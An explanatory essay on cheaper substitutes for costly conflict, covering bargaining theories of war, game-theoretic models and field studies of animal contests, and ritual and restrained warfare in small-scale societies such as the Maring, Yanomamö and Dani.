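# Cheaper substitutes for fighting among animals, people and states

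## Why costly fights happen and what a substitute must do

A conflict substitute is a practice that settles a dispute or defuses a threat with smaller losses than the full fight, the larger conflict it replaces. Many animals display to a rival before either risks a wound. Armies have sent out champions, families have accepted payment for a killing, gentlemen have dueled under agreed rules, and governments have handed boundary disputes to arbitrators. The loser can usually still start the full fight, and will do so if it looks better than accepting the result.

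The most directly relevant theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war is expensive. They could agree at the start to whatever division of territory or power the war would produce, and keep everything the fighting would destroy. Even a side that expects to gain more than it spends would gain more still from the same result without the spending. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides fail to find a deal. Lake and Wan (2025), in an essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), describe this view of war as the modern paradigm.

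### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, B wins it with probability 0.4, and the fight costs each of them 20. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 40 to A (0.6 × 100 − 20) and 20 to B (0.4 × 100 − 20). Any division that gives A more than 40 and B more than 20 is better for both than fighting, so A's share can lie anywhere between 40 and 80.

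These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width, 40, is the two sides' combined cost of fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon proved that such a range always exists under fairly mild assumptions: fighting is costly, A has some true probability of winning, neither side seeks risk, and the prize can be divided finely enough.

### Why bargaining still fails

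Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might miss the range anyway: private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that nobody can divide.

Private information matters because each side knows more than the other about its own forces and determination, and has a motive to exaggerate them. Jackson and Morelli (2009) give an example in *The Reasons for Wars*. Country A is equally likely to be strong, with a three in four chance of winning a war, or weak, with a one in four chance, and only A knows which it is. The prize is again worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong A will accept no less than 65. A weak A can pose as strong, so B can guarantee peace only by offering A 65 in either case, which leaves B with 35. B can expect 40 from war, so it prefers to fight. If a strong A could prove its strength with little loss, B could give A 75 with proof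 and 25 without it, and would keep 50 on average. Jackson and Morelli see this as a reason for military parades and public weapons tests.

A party cannot prove its strength or determination to a rival with words alone. In Fearon's model, if an announcement by itself could win a better offer, every state would make it, whatever its true strength, and the rival would learn nothing. A costly signal can inform the rival because it is an act that a weaker or less determined party would find too burdensome to copy. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops and making public promises that a leader would be punished at home for breaking. Some of these acts persuade because they create a real danger of war. Some facts cannot be proved to a rival at all. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put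 the odds at about even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

The inability to commit is a separate problem, and it can cause war even between parties who know everything about each other. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. A party that expects its rival to grow stronger faces a similar problem, because the rival cannot commit to honoring today's terms once it is stronger. Jackson and Morelli consider commitment problems probably the most pervasive cause of failed bargaining.

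Fearon found indivisible stakes a less convincing explanation for war. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but the other can take money or land instead, or the claimants can draw lots. He noted that Mafia families apparently avoided internal wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) extends this argument by treating a war over an indivisible prize as a destructive lottery. Both sides would do better with a peaceful lottery at the same odds, but the loser may not honor the result. Powell therefore argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem too.

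Jackson and Morelli add two causes: leaders who gain from a war while others bear the losses, and disputes among three or more parties in which some pair can always do better by ganging up on the rest. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that which dispute turns violent is close to random. That seems right, and it applies to substitutes as well. The theory identifies what a substitute has to fix but cannot predict which dispute the substitute will fail to settle.

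### A cheaper contest with the same odds

If A and B replace the war with a contest that A still wins with probability 0.6, but that costs each side only 2, the contest is worth 58 to A and 38 to B. Each gains 18 compared with war.

Whether a side accepts a substitute depends on its chance of winning a war as well as on what the war would destroy. If the two sides settled their dispute with a free coin toss, each could expect 50, and A would agree because war is worth only 40 to A. If A's chance of winning a war rose above 0.7, however, war would be worth more than 50 to A, and A would refuse the toss. *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), an experiment also titled *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device*, examined this case. In its model, evenly matched players agree to a coin flip, but a much stronger player prefers to fight. In the laboratory, the coin flip prevented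 some, but not all, of the fights between fairly even players. A substitute that ignores strength is most likely to work when the two sides are about equally strong.

### What makes a loser accept the result

Suppose A wins the contest and B gets nothing. B will start the war anyway, because war is still worth 20 to B and accepting the result is worth zero. A would have an even stronger reason to fight after losing, since war is worth 40 to A. The compliance condition is that the loser must do better by accepting the result than by starting the full fight, and a bare winner-take-all contest fails it for both sides.

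One of the three ways to meet the condition is to penalize defiance, through a court, angry neighbors, a ruined reputation or the fear of a god. The penalty must exceed 20 to deter B and 40 to deter A, the favorite.

Another is for the contest to change the loser's mind about the war. War is worth nothing to B once B believes that A would win it with probability 0.8 or more, and worth nothing to A once A believes that its own chance is 0.2 or less. A contest must be quite informative to meet both conditions, because the two revised estimates, weighted by how often each result occurs, must average to the original 0.6. If A's chance falls to 0.2 after a defeat, it has to rise to about 0.87 after a victory. A coin toss leaves the estimate at 0.6 whoever wins.

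The remaining way is to cap the stakes so that the loser keeps enough to make renewed fighting unattractive. B must keep at least 20 if it loses, and A at least 40. That leaves 40 of the 100 to compete for, which equals the width of the bargaining range.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fight | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Winner-take-all contest, loser complies | 58 | 38 | 96 |
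| Winner-take-all contest, loser starts the war | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| Capped contest, loser complies | 62 | 34 | 96 |

A contest that the loser ignores is worse than no contest, since the parties pay for both.

The three remedies can be combined, so none has to be enough alone. With a prize of 100, the loser complies when k is at least 100q − c − d, where q is the loser's chance of winning the full fight as it looks after the contest, c is the cost of that fight, d is the extra cost of defiance and k is what the loser keeps by complying. If defiance costs B an extra 10, for instance, B needs to keep only 10.

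Caps can fail when the winner's share is itself a source of power, because the settlement then shifts the odds of the next fight. If the land A wins raises its chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.8, fighting would then be worth nothing to B, and A could demand the 20 that B kept. Foreseeing this, B may fight at the start. Fearon interprets the Winter War of 1939 partly in this way, arguing that Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union because its leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there.

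In an experiment reported in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), people who lost a coin flip usually accepted the result, even though in theory they could expect to earn more by fighting. The 198 students competed in pairs for a prize worth one dollar. A coin flip provisionally assigned the prize, and either player could then refuse the result and force a contest in which both spent money to raise their chances of winning. In theory, that contest was worth a quarter of the prize to each player, so no loser should have accepted the flip. Losers accepted in 58 percent of cases when the experimenters imposed the flip and in 61 percent when players could choose it for free. When each player had to pay a small fee to see the flip, losers accepted in 78 percent of cases.

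The fee seems to have worked as a costly signal of willingness to cooperate, but it also discouraged people from using the flip. Both players paid it in only 26 percent of rounds, and pairs avoided a fight in just 20 percent of rounds, compared with 54 percent when the flip was compulsory. The same two people played each other for 30 rounds, so a loser could hope to win the next flip and had a reputation to protect. This is decent evidence that repeated dealings can provide the penalty for defying the result, but much weaker evidence about a single dispute over something the loser cannot bear to lose.

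### Moral hazard

Even a substitute that losers obey can do harm if its lower cost leads the two sides to start more disputes or demand more. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard. In the example, a war costs the two sides 40 in total and a contest costs 4, so the saving is gone if they hold ten contests for every war they would have fought. If one contest in twenty also ends in war, the average cost of a contest rises to 6, and the saving is gone at just under seven contests per war.

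The extra contests might come from claimants with weak claims. A claimant with a 10 percent chance of winning would never start a war, because its expected value to them is −10, but a contest with the same odds is worth 8. If custom obliges the other side to accept every challenge, claims too weak to justify a war become worth pressing.

In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) found in a formal model that peace talks can make war more likely by encouraging players to arm. Two players first decide in secret whether to pay to arm, and then bargain. Without talks, war breaks out only when both have armed. Talks allow some of these armed pairs to settle. But the risk of war, like the cost of arming, discourages players from arming. When talks lower that risk, more players arm, until an armed player is again about as likely to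 end up in a war as before. Suppose that 60 percent of players arm without talks, so 36 percent of pairs go to war. If talks push arming to 68 percent and each armed player still faces a 60 percent risk of war, about 41 percent of pairs go to war.

The result assumes, among other things, that war is not too destructive and that arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive. It also depends on how the talks work. A mediator who hears each side in private, and sometimes keeps a strong player from learning that the opponent is weak, can get strong players to accept less. In the model, such a mediator makes peace more likely without encouraging anyone to arm, and needs no power to enforce the terms.

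### Four kinds of substitute

Substitutes differ in how they bring the loser to comply, and many historical practices mix the methods.

Some substitutes, such as displays and trials of strength, give both sides a better estimate of each contestant's ability to win a full fight, which biologists call resource holding potential. They can work without any authority because the loser backs down in response to what the contest has shown. They suit disputes that arise from private information, but do little for a party that could win now and fears its position will worsen.

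Other substitutes depend on obedience to a third party, such as a judge, an arbitrator or an oracle. The verdict need not reflect the sides' relative strength, as long as someone can penalize defiance. Powell compares a lottery between states to arbitration between firms, which saves legal fees only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The enforcer's motives then matter too, as Jackson and Morelli point out about international organizations.

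A substitute can also shift harm to others, as when champions or proxy forces do the fighting. The principals then lose less, which can make them less careful, and the total harm may not fall. In the example, if outsiders bore 15 of each side's 20 in war losses, A and B would each lose only 5. The bargaining range would narrow from 40 to 10, but a war would still do the full 40 of damage.

Finally, a party can carry out a threat symbolically. Sometimes the prize matters less than the threat itself. Fearon observed that a leader may choose a destructive war over a concession for fear of what other states would conclude from the concession. A token reprisal can protect that reputation with little harm if the audience accepts it as keeping the threat. Surrogate goals, a proposal for AI agents, would give threats a harmless target. The agent adopts an extra goal that it did not originally care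 about, to draw threats away from what it does care about. Ideally, this would be a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none worse off, however they would have bargained without it.

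## Animal contests: displays, trials of strength and deadly fights

Many animals settle disputes within their species without serious injury, although they have no judge to make the loser comply. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack when a rival turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) called such contests "limited war" in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. The winner gains mates or territory, so one might expect natural selection to favor males that fight as dangerously as they can.

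### From the good of the species to the good of the individual

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behavior, believed that animals limit their aggression to avoid endangering the survival of their species. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a review of a later book by Maynard Smith, retells one of his examples. Two male cichlid fish display side-on, then beat their tails, then grip and pull each other by the mouth, and either can back out at any stage. A fish that lunges while its rival is still showing its unprotected flank stops before its teeth touch. The reviewer adds that Lorenz probably exaggerated the importance of such restraint.

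The problem with Lorenz's explanation is that a fish that bit the exposed flank would win more contests and leave more offspring, so the habit would spread even if the species suffered. Maynard Smith and Price accepted that selection between groups can produce adaptations, but only in rather special circumstances. They looked instead for ways that restraint could benefit the animal showing it.

Their central concept was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once nearly the whole population has adopted it. Write W(y, x) for the average reproductive success of an animal that plays y in a population that plays x. Then x is an ESS if, for every alternative y, one of two things holds:

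- W(y, x) < W(x, x), so the newcomer does worse than the residents.
- W(y, x) = W(x, x) and W(y, y) < W(x, y), so the newcomer does equally well while it is rare, but worse than the residents once it often meets its own kind.

The tie rule guards against a harmless newcomer that becomes common by chance.

Maynard Smith and Price then simulated contests on a computer. At each move an animal could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the rival. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, while one that retreated unharmed lost nothing. Uninjured animals also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest.

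Maynard Smith and Price compared five strategies. A Hawk always fights dangerously. A Mouse never does, and flees from any rival that does. A Bully attacks, but backs down if the rival keeps hitting back. A Retaliator fights conventionally, but answers a dangerous attack with one of its own. A Prober-Retaliator behaves similarly, but occasionally attacks to see whether the rival will retaliate. Over 2,000 contests for each pairing, a Hawk in a population of Retaliators scored an average of −18.1 per contest, while the Retaliators averaged 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an evolutionarily stable strategy, and that animals hold back because a dangerous attack provokes a dangerous reply.

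Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace the retaliator to George Price's knowledge of Cold War deterrence theory, which the 1973 article never mentioned. They add that the biologists Gale and Eaves questioned the numerical result within two years. In the published payoffs, Mouse and Retaliator both average 29.0, whether they meet their own kind or each other, so Retaliator fails the tie rule. Mice can drift into the population, and once they exceed about 7 percent, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators by exploiting them. The simulation still gives a good reason why reckless Hawks fare badly, but it does not show that pure retaliation is stable.

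### The Hawk–Dove game

People often describe the 1973 model as the Hawk–Dove game, but that is a different and simpler model. Suppose two animals meet over a prize worth 40, and a serious injury costs 100. Hawks fight until one is injured. Doves only display, and retreat if the rival attacks. Each animal has an even chance against a rival of its own type, which gives these average payoffs:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
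|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 |

Neither type can take over. A lone Hawk among Doves scores 40 while the Doves score 20, and a lone Dove among Hawks scores 0 while the Hawks score −30. If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk averages 40 − 70p and a Dove averages 20 − 20p. These averages are equal when p is 0.4, so the stable population has 40 percent Hawks, or consists of animals that each play Hawk 40 percent of the time. Two Hawks meet in 16 percent of encounters.

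Every animal then averages 12, compared with 20 if rivals could settle without injury. Individual selection can therefore explain some restraint, but it produces less than would be best for the species.

Making fights less dangerous can leave the animals worse off. If an injury lowers an animal's payoff by 50 rather than 100, the stable share of Hawks doubles to 80 percent, 64 percent of encounters turn violent and the average payoff falls to 4. This is moral hazard, though no animal in the model plans or calculates.

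### Harmless contests can waste the whole prize

The Hawk–Dove game assumes that two Doves settle their dispute without spending time or energy. Maynard Smith (1974) dropped this assumption in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. He distinguished tournaments, such as antler pushing, in which strength decides, from displays from which the rivals learn little about who would win a real fight. The animal that continues a display longer wins, and both spend time and energy until one gives up.

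No fixed limit is stable in such a contest. If every animal were ready to lose up to 10 units by waiting, one prepared to wait slightly longer would always win. If every animal were ready to lose up to 30 units for a prize worth 40, each would end up 10 units worse off on average, and an animal that left at once would do better. The stable strategy is to pick the limit at random from an exponential distribution whose average equals the value of the prize.

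With a prize of 40, each animal wins half the time, for an average of 20, and loses an average of 20 by waiting. The average gain is zero, which is worse than the average of 12 in the Hawk–Dove game, despite the injuries in that game. A contest in which nobody gets hurt can therefore use up the full value of the prize. The contestants do not starve, because the 40 measures only the advantage of winning over having to look elsewhere.

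Maynard Smith noted that a coin toss would avoid the waste. Animals could achieve much the same thing by using any difference that both can see. Suppose the first to arrive at a territory is always ready to wait longer than the territory is worth, and the latecomer always leaves at once. Each animal is first about half the time, so each averages 20. A latecomer that breaks the rule gains nothing, because the owner will outlast any wait worth making. Leaving therefore meets the compliance condition without an enforcer. The rule works in the model even if owners are no stronger than intruders, and the opposite rule, under which the owner always leaves, would be just as stable.

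The speckled wood butterfly once looked like a good example. Males perch in sunlit patches on the forest floor and wait for females. In an experiment published in 1978, the biologist Nick Davies netted the owner of a patch, let another male settle there and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time, after a brief flight.

Later work did not confirm the result. Leimar and McNamara describe field observations in which owners that had left for a time usually recaptured their sunspots after an aerial contest. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win. In many species, owners do tend to beat intruders, but probably because they are stronger or have more reason to value the place. The theory that animals obey an arbitrary rule of ownership is elegant, but the evidence for it is thin.

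### Measuring the rival

Maynard Smith and Price gave all their simulated animals the same fighting ability, although they noted that an animal good at pushing or bellowing is probably good at dangerous fighting too. In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker made that link central. He argued that animals fight conventionally to find out which would win an all-out fight. The likely loser can then leave without injury. Rivals escalate when they are too evenly matched for the conventional phase to show who would win.

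Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar turned this idea into a model, the sequential assessment game, in 1983. It works as follows:

1. Two rivals begin with only a poor idea of which is stronger.
2. They interact, for instance by pushing, and each receives an impression of their relative strength. The impression is right on average but blurred by chance, and obtaining it costs time, energy or some risk of injury.
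3. Each animal combines its impressions so far into an average. Chance errors partly cancel out, so an average of four equally noisy impressions has half the typical error of one, and an average of 25 has a fifth.
4. An animal leaves when its estimate is bad enough that continuing no longer looks worthwhile. Otherwise the rivals interact again.

Rivals quickly detect a large difference in strength despite errors in their assessments, so the weaker animal leaves early and suffers little. Closely matched rivals need more samples and fight for longer, and the weaker one sometimes wins because its opponent misjudges the difference. A version of the model with several kinds of behavior predicts that rivals start with displays that take little effort and reveal little, then move on to more demanding and informative behavior if it is still unclear which animal is stronger. Contests between males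 of the cichlid *Nannacara anomala* broadly followed this pattern, according to Leimar and McNamara, although contests in some other species have no clear phases.

Red deer are the best-known example. During the autumn rut, rival stags often begin by roaring at each other. If neither gives way, they may walk side by side, and some pairs then lock antlers and push. The antlers' many points help a stag grip its opponent, twist it off balance and parry thrusts at the head and neck. In *The logical stag*, Clutton-Brock, Albon and Gibson (1979) found that stags fight most often and most intensely when they have most to gain, and tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat.

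Displays replace many fights between stags, but the remaining fights do more harm than the term "limited war" suggests. Fighting permanently injures up to 6 percent of rutting stags each year. At a 6 percent annual risk, a stag would have about a 27 percent chance of permanent injury over five ruts. Clutton-Brock (1982) reports in *The Functions of Antlers* that about a quarter of the stags on the Scottish island of Rum showed some damage each rut, including broken antlers. In two samples of Russian red deer, the rut accounted for 13 and 29 percent of adult male deaths.

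Biologists also disagree about whether antlers help rivals judge each other. Leimar and McNamara cite a review by Douglas Emlen in which weapons typically start out small and dangerous, then evolve to be larger and more elaborate as males use them to assess status. Clutton-Brock doubted this was true of deer. Many studies that linked antler size to dominance had compared animals of very different ages, and a stag that loses its antlers may attract challenges simply because it has lost its main weapon. He thought fighting was the only function of antlers supported by compelling evidence.

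### Why weak animals do not bluff

A display can replace a fight only if weak animals cannot easily copy it. Some displays are hard to fake because they depend on the animal's body. A stag's roar, for example, is a reliable sign of its size or strength, because a weak stag would lack the energy or the physical ability to roar impressively.

When two funnel-web spiders dispute a web, they vibrate it early in the contest, which reveals any difference in mass, and the smaller spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can turn it into a winner. The deception works because spiders in the wild can't add weight this way, so their rivals have had no reason to evolve a defense against it.

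Signals of determination are less reliable. Maynard Smith argued that an animal should not reveal how long it intends to continue. If rivals believed such signals, every animal would claim it would go on forever, much as every state in Fearon's model would claim to be strong. Observations of birds only partly support him, because more motivated birds tend to use stronger threats. Enquist's 1985 explanation is that an animal that pretends to be highly motivated may provoke an attack from a rival that really is. Leimar and McNamara still regard threats as an open problem for the theory, because many animals use long sequences of different threats that no model predicts in detail.

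Punishment can also keep a signal honest, even when the signal is easy to produce. In a 2004 experiment, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale studied paper wasps, whose black facial markings vary with body size and social dominance. They painted some wasps to change their markings, gave others a sham treatment that left the pattern unchanged, and staged contests between unfamiliar pairs. Winners were considerably more aggressive towards losers with altered markings than towards losers in the control group. A few extra dark marks probably take few resources to grow, but a weak wasp that has them may have to defend a rank it cannot hold.

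Maynard Smith and Price suggested that bluffing and disbelief could reinforce each other. If some animals fight recklessly, rivals do well to avoid them, so others gain by feigning rage. Once many animals feign it, rivals gain by challenging them. A recognizable sign of rage that no animal could fake would then be valuable. A possible example they gave was musth, a periodic state in male elephants in which glands on the head release a dark fluid and other elephants keep their distance.

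### Do animals really compare themselves with their rivals?

The sequential assessment game depends on mutual assessment, in which an animal quits because it judges that its rival is stronger. In the alternative, self-assessment, an animal persists until it reaches the limit of what it will endure, without gauging its rival. The stronger contestant usually wins either way, so researchers cannot tell from the outcome which process produced it.

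The length of a contest can also mislead, because closer matches can last longer, as mutual assessment predicts, even when neither animal assesses the other. Suppose that each animal ignores its rival and gives up after as many minutes as its strength on a scale of 1 to 10. A contest between animals of strength 3 and 9 then lasts 3 minutes, while one between animals of strength 8 and 9 lasts 8 minutes. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, note that most earlier studies in favor of mutual assessment had used analyses that could not separate it from the alternatives.

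A better test is to examine the loser's strength and the winner's strength separately. In the example, replacing the winner of strength 9 with one of strength 4 would leave the first contest at 3 minutes, because only the loser's limit determines its length. Under mutual assessment, a stronger winner should shorten the contest, because the loser recognizes the mismatch sooner.

| How the loser decides | If the loser is stronger | If the winner is stronger |
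|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, each animal bears only its own costs | Longer contest | Little or no effect |
| Self-assessment, rivals also inflict costs on each other | Longer contest | Shorter contest |
| Mutual assessment | Longer contest | Shorter contest |

When rivals injure or tire each other, a strong winner pushes the loser to its limit sooner, so animals that each fight to their own limit can appear to be assessing each other. Evenly matched pairs help distinguish these explanations. Two strong animals should fight for longer than two weak ones if each fights to its own limit, but not if they assess each other.

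Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, applied this reasoning to 80 effect sizes from 36 species. Each effect size measured how closely contest length tracked the fighting ability of either winners or losers. They classed contests as more harmful in the 22 species that use weapons on each other, and less harmful in the other 14. They expected mutual assessment in the more harmful contests, where an animal has most to gain by recognizing a hopeless fight early.

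The results were the reverse of those expected. In species with dangerous or exhausting contests, stronger losers fought for longer on average, while the winner's strength had no consistent effect, a pattern that indicates self-assessment. Species with safer, less tiring contests showed no consistent pattern. Five seemed to use self-assessment, five seemed to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

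The result is an average over very different animals, and the presence of weapons is a rough measure of how damaging a fight is. Results also varied greatly from sample to sample. A single figure for a whole contest may also hide a change in assessment method partway through. Camerlink and colleagues cite killifish that use mutual assessment in the opening phase and self-assessment once the fight escalates. In their own experiment with 316 young pigs, animals that had been in only one earlier contest seemed to use mutual assessment before a fight began, but not during it. Pigs with either no experience or intense experience of fighting showed only self-assessment.

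Other recent studies also sit badly with the standard account:

- Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, drew on 633 clashes between groups of banded mongooses in Uganda, of which they could analyze 253 in detail. Losing groups were more likely to have fought physically if they had many adult males, while the number of males on the winning side had no clear effect. Groups seem to escalate according to their own numbers, even though clashes with other groups cause at least a tenth of the adult deaths whose cause is known.
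- Red deer roaring is itself less certain evidence than it once seemed, according to Jennings, Elwood and colleagues (2012), in *Vocal rate as an assessment process during fallow deer contests*. In 51 fights between fallow bucks, winners and losers groaned at similar rates, and each buck's rate followed its rival's. The researchers concluded that bucks attend to the opponent without comparing it with themselves.
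- Green, Kelley and Caves (2025), in *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, showed male swordtail fish two animated rivals at once. The average size of the two rivals predicted a male's behavior better than his own size or his size relative to the larger rival.

Once animals use their weapons, the evidence better supports an endurance contest, in which the loser stops because it has reached its limit. Textbooks tend to present ritual fighting as an exchange of information that lets the weaker animal leave before it uses much energy or is badly hurt. That probably describes some displays, and in particular the opening phases of some contests. The stronger animal still wins most endurance contests. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* describes damselfly duels in which the weaker male conceded in more than 90 percent of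 encounters. If the males had been assessing each other, close matches should have lasted longer, but they did not. An endurance contest spares the animals less energy and injury than an exchange of information would, because the loser continues to its limit even in a hopeless mismatch.

Massote and colleagues suggest several reasons why animals with weapons might not assess their rivals. They may be unable to gather the information while grappling, or animals with large weapons may also be better at withstanding a rival's weapons. The researchers favor the explanation that weapons evolve where losing is disastrous for an animal's chances of reproducing. Such an animal has reason to fight on even if it knows that its rival is stronger.

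### Fights to the death

In the Hawk–Dove game, the loss from an injury is largely the loss of future chances to breed, so it is smaller for an animal with little future ahead of it. If the prize is still worth 40 but the loss from injury falls to 30, a Hawk gets an average of 5 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets nothing against a Hawk. Hawks also do better against Doves, so the whole population becomes Hawks. They average 5 each, although they would average 20 if they could settle peacefully.

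Maynard Smith and Price found the same weakness in their own model. If retreating unharmed is as bad for an animal as a serious injury, as it might be when its reproduction depends on a single battle, Hawk becomes the best strategy. Leimar and McNamara conclude that the crucial factor in whether animals fight dangerously is how much a win now is worth compared with the chance to breed later, not the threat of retaliation, which the 1973 article put at the center.

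Assessing an opponent does not always prevent deaths in such cases. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over the webs of females, which are hard to find. A version of the sequential assessment game that allows for dangerous fighting fits their contests well and predicts whether a fight will end in retreat or fatal injury.

In some fig wasp species, males compete for the females inside a single fig, and a male that loses rarely reproduces. They fight with enlarged mandibles, often to the death, and do not give up even against stronger opponents. Injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge in each fig. Male damselflies, by contrast, have no weapons, and those that lose can look for another territory or try a different way of mating.

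Newly emerged honeybee queens also fight to the death, although they are probably close relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony. A queen that retreated would keep nothing, so the compliance condition fails even when she is clearly outmatched. Queens' stings and fig wasps' mandibles have evolved to injure and kill, and show no sign of the shift toward display that Emlen saw in the weapons of many other animals.

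## Restrained and ritual warfare in small-scale societies

Small-scale societies, communities of a few hundred or a few thousand people without a state, usually had no court or police force that could make an enemy accept a result. Many still fought some battles under rules. The opening stages of a quarrel could show which side was stronger, as they do between rival stags. Unlike stags, people could also call in neutral neighbors or pay compensation for the dead. Anthropologists disagree about how many lives these practices saved.

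### Fights in stages

The Maring, who farm in the mountains of New Guinea, went to war in stages. The anthropologist Roy Rappaport lived among them in 1962 and 1963 and described this in *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968). A killing, a theft or a quarrel over a woman could lead to a "nothing fight," in which the two sides cleared a piece of ground, lined up behind large wooden shields and shot arrows at each other, often for several days. They seldom killed anyone. Tempers had time to cool, and men with relatives on both sides could stand by and shout at the fighters to make peace. Andrew Vayda, who also worked among the Maring, thought each side used these days to see how many men and allies the other could bring.

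If nobody brokered a settlement, the two sides withdrew for rituals and came back with axes and spears for a "true fight," which could last for weeks. Some ended in a truce once both sides had had enough, and others in a rout, in which the winners burned houses and killed men, women and children. After a truce, each side planted a shrub called *rumbim*. It could not fight again until it had raised enough pigs to repay its allies and its dead ancestors, which took years. The Maring believed the ancestors would not help a group that attacked before repaying them.

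A nothing fight had no winner, so neither side had to accept defeat. It gave both sides time, information and a chance to stop. Staying at home was risky. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley notes in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that when an enemy refused a challenge, Maring challengers invaded its territory at once.

The Yanomamö, who live in the forests on both sides of the border between Venezuela and Brazil, had more levels of escalation in their fighting. Napoleon Chagnon, an anthropologist who first visited them in 1964, described these levels. In a chest-pounding duel, one man thrust out his chest and let an opponent punch it as hard as he could, perhaps several times, then delivered as many blows in return. Men fought these duels in response to accusations of cowardice, stinginess or slander, often at feasts between villages. Club fights usually began over adultery. One man leaned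 on his pole, offered the top of his head, took a blow and then struck back.

Once blood flowed, relatives tended to grab poles and join in. A headman could sometimes keep the fight from escalating further by standing over it with a drawn bow and threatening to shoot anyone who tried to kill. Spear fights, which were rare, were more serious than club fights, and raids were more serious still. In a raid, men crept up on an enemy village, shot someone and fled. A death in a duel could lead straight to raids between the two sides.

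Chagnon saw the duels as alternatives to killing, since two men could satisfy their honor and part. Even with the duels, he estimated in 1988 that violence caused about 30 percent of deaths among adult Yanomamö men in the area he studied. Brian Ferguson, another anthropologist, blames much of that violence on outsiders, whose steel tools gave villages something new to fight over. The duels may well have prevented some killings, but nobody has counted the quarrels that would have turned deadly without them.

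### Songs and coups

In parts of the Arctic, especially East Greenland, two Inuit with a grievance could hold a song contest. Each beat a drum and sang songs ridiculing the other in front of an audience, and the exchange could resume at later gatherings for years. The contest rewarded the better singer, regardless of who was in the right. The legal anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel wrote in *The Law of Primitive Man* (1954) that a song contest could settle any dispute except a killing.

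In a song contest, singers risked their standing in a small community where they could not avoid their neighbors. The audience had no formal power to end the contest, but it decided the winner by laughing, and a humiliated loser might move away. A singer who lost his temper and used his fists also lost face. The contest worked when neighbors' opinion was a strong enough penalty for defiance. People did not rely on it for worse grievances, and they usually answered a killing with another killing.

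Counting coup, a custom of the North American Plains, is the best known of these practices and the least like a substitute for fighting. A coup was an act of daring that a warrior could later recount. *War Before Civilization* lists charging alone into a group of enemies, stealing a horse from their camp, saving a wounded comrade and killing an enemy with a hand-held weapon. Touching a live enemy also counted, as did being among the first three or four to touch a dead one. Killing from a distance with an arrow or a bullet was useful but earned no coup.

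Each of these acts carried a serious risk of death, so it was a credible signal of courage and earned a warrior reputation among his own people. The two sides had no agreement that an enemy must let himself be touched, and no umpire to stop the fight. Plains warriors tried to kill one another in large numbers, and often did. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, plans to present counting coup and single combat as historical precedents for safe Pareto improvements, while discussing important differences. Counting coup is a weak precedent because the touching took place during a deadly fight and did not stop it.

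### Small battles and high death rates

Reports of arranged battles persuaded many writers that war without states was more like sport than slaughter. Early on the day of a battle, the Dugum Dani of western New Guinea sent a herald to the enemy border to shout a challenge. If the enemy declined, the challengers went home. Among the Huli, also of New Guinea, archers stood 50 to 100 yards apart, although their bows were really effective only within 50 yards. Battles in many parts of the world stopped after a few serious casualties.

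Keeley replies that these battles were only the most visible part of war. In most such societies, small raids were the most common form of combat and massacres the rarest. He also points out that all battles, including those between modern armies, need some mutual agreement because either side can usually retreat. Some weapons also fit badly with the idea of war as a game. Some Shoshone groups in Nevada smeared arrowheads with rotted blood, a poison that would have been useless for hunting because it would have taken days or weeks to kill the animal.

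Karl Heider, who studied the Dani in the 1960s, first saw long-range battles and occasional ambushes, which the Dani fought partly to satisfy the ghosts of their dead. Then, at dawn one day in June 1966, one part of a Dani alliance attacked another and killed about 125 people. Heider concluded that Dani war alternated between a ritual phase that lasted for years and a short phase of surprise attack that changed alliances and territory. The ritual battles had regulated fighting with the alliance's shared enemy but did not protect its members from each other.

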